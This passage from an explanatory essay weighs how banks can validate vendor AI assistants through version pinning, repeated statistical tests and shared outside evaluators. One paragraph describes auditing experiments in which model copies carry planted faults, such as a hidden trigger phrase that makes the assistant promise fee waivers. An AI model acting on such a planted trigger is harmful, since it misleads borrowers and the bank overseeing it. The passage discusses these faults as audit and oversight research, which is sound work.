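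Version pinning keeps the bank on one fixed version of the model until the bank chooses to move or the vendor withdraws it. Borrowers therefore talk to the model the bank validated, and the bank has time to collect real outcomes. But if the vendor keeps each version available for twelve months and a full review takes four, the bank gets eight months of validated use and has to start reviewing the replacement halfway through them. A pinned version also keeps its faults, including any that the vendor has fixed in newer versions. Pinning doesn't prevent changes to the bank's own instructions or policy documents, which can alter the replies just as much.

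Running an open model on the bank's own computers is the most secure form of pinning, because no vendor can withdraw it. The bank then has to maintain the model and decide when it has become too old.

A bank that can't pin a model version can repeat its tests instead, and repeat tests are also useful with a pinned version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong fees from 2% to 4%, a bank would need about 1,140 replies from each version. If it runs 20 independent tests after each update, each with a 5% chance of signalling a change when there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm per update is about 64%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the bank would need more replies to detect the same rise.

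These tests show whether the behaviour they measure has changed, which is often enough to decide whether to accept an update, but they don't show why. If the assistant starts leaving out hardship plans, the cause could be new raters, a different reward model or an unrelated software change, and only the vendor can find out which.

### One evaluation for many banks

Defenders of validation can reply that each bank doesn't have to do all this work itself. An outside evaluator could examine a vendor's model, re-examine it after each update, and share its reports with every bank that uses the model. The agencies already accept outside validation, and Morrison Foerster notes that the September proposal would also let banks manage third-party risk by joining a consortium, taking part in a standard-setting organisation, or considering auditors' findings.

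Sharing the work would make some large tests practical for banks. Putting an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of serious failures requires checking 30,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, which few banks would devote to one assistant, but fifty banks could each contribute 50 hours.

If the vendor agreed to a confidential review, an evaluator might also be able to read the preference data, test the reward model, and use tools that need access to activations, which no single bank can do. Fifty banks that refused to buy without such a review would have more influence over the vendor than any one of them. This could partly restore effective challenge, which a bank loses when it buys a model it has no power to change.

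The banks would need to know whether the evaluator was any good, and the auditing experiments suggest a way to find out. The vendor could prepare ten copies of a model with planted faults, such as promising a waiver to anyone who says that a colleague has already agreed to one, and ten without. The evaluator would examine all twenty without knowing which had the faults. If it flagged eight of the faulty copies and one of the others, banks would have reason to trust its methods, at least for faults of that kind. If it flagged eight in each group, its reports would not help banks tell faulty models from sound ones. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying audit tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best represent future commercial ones.

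If banks share an evaluator and it misses a fault, every bank that relied on its report has that fault. A second evaluator would help only if it used different methods, for the same reason that agreement between similar models proves little. An evaluator that depends on the vendor for access or fees may also hesitate to publish a bad result.

Even a very good evaluator would examine only the vendor's model. The assistant that borrowers use also depends on each bank's instructions, documents and rules for passing cases to staff, so each bank would still have to test its own version. Under the September proposal, a bank would also remain liable for what a vendor does when carrying out regulated banking activities for it. An evaluator also cannot settle a question of values by reading more records. It could report that 80% of raters preferred warm replies to frank ones and that none of them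 had ever been in arrears, but each bank would have to decide whether those were the right people to ask.
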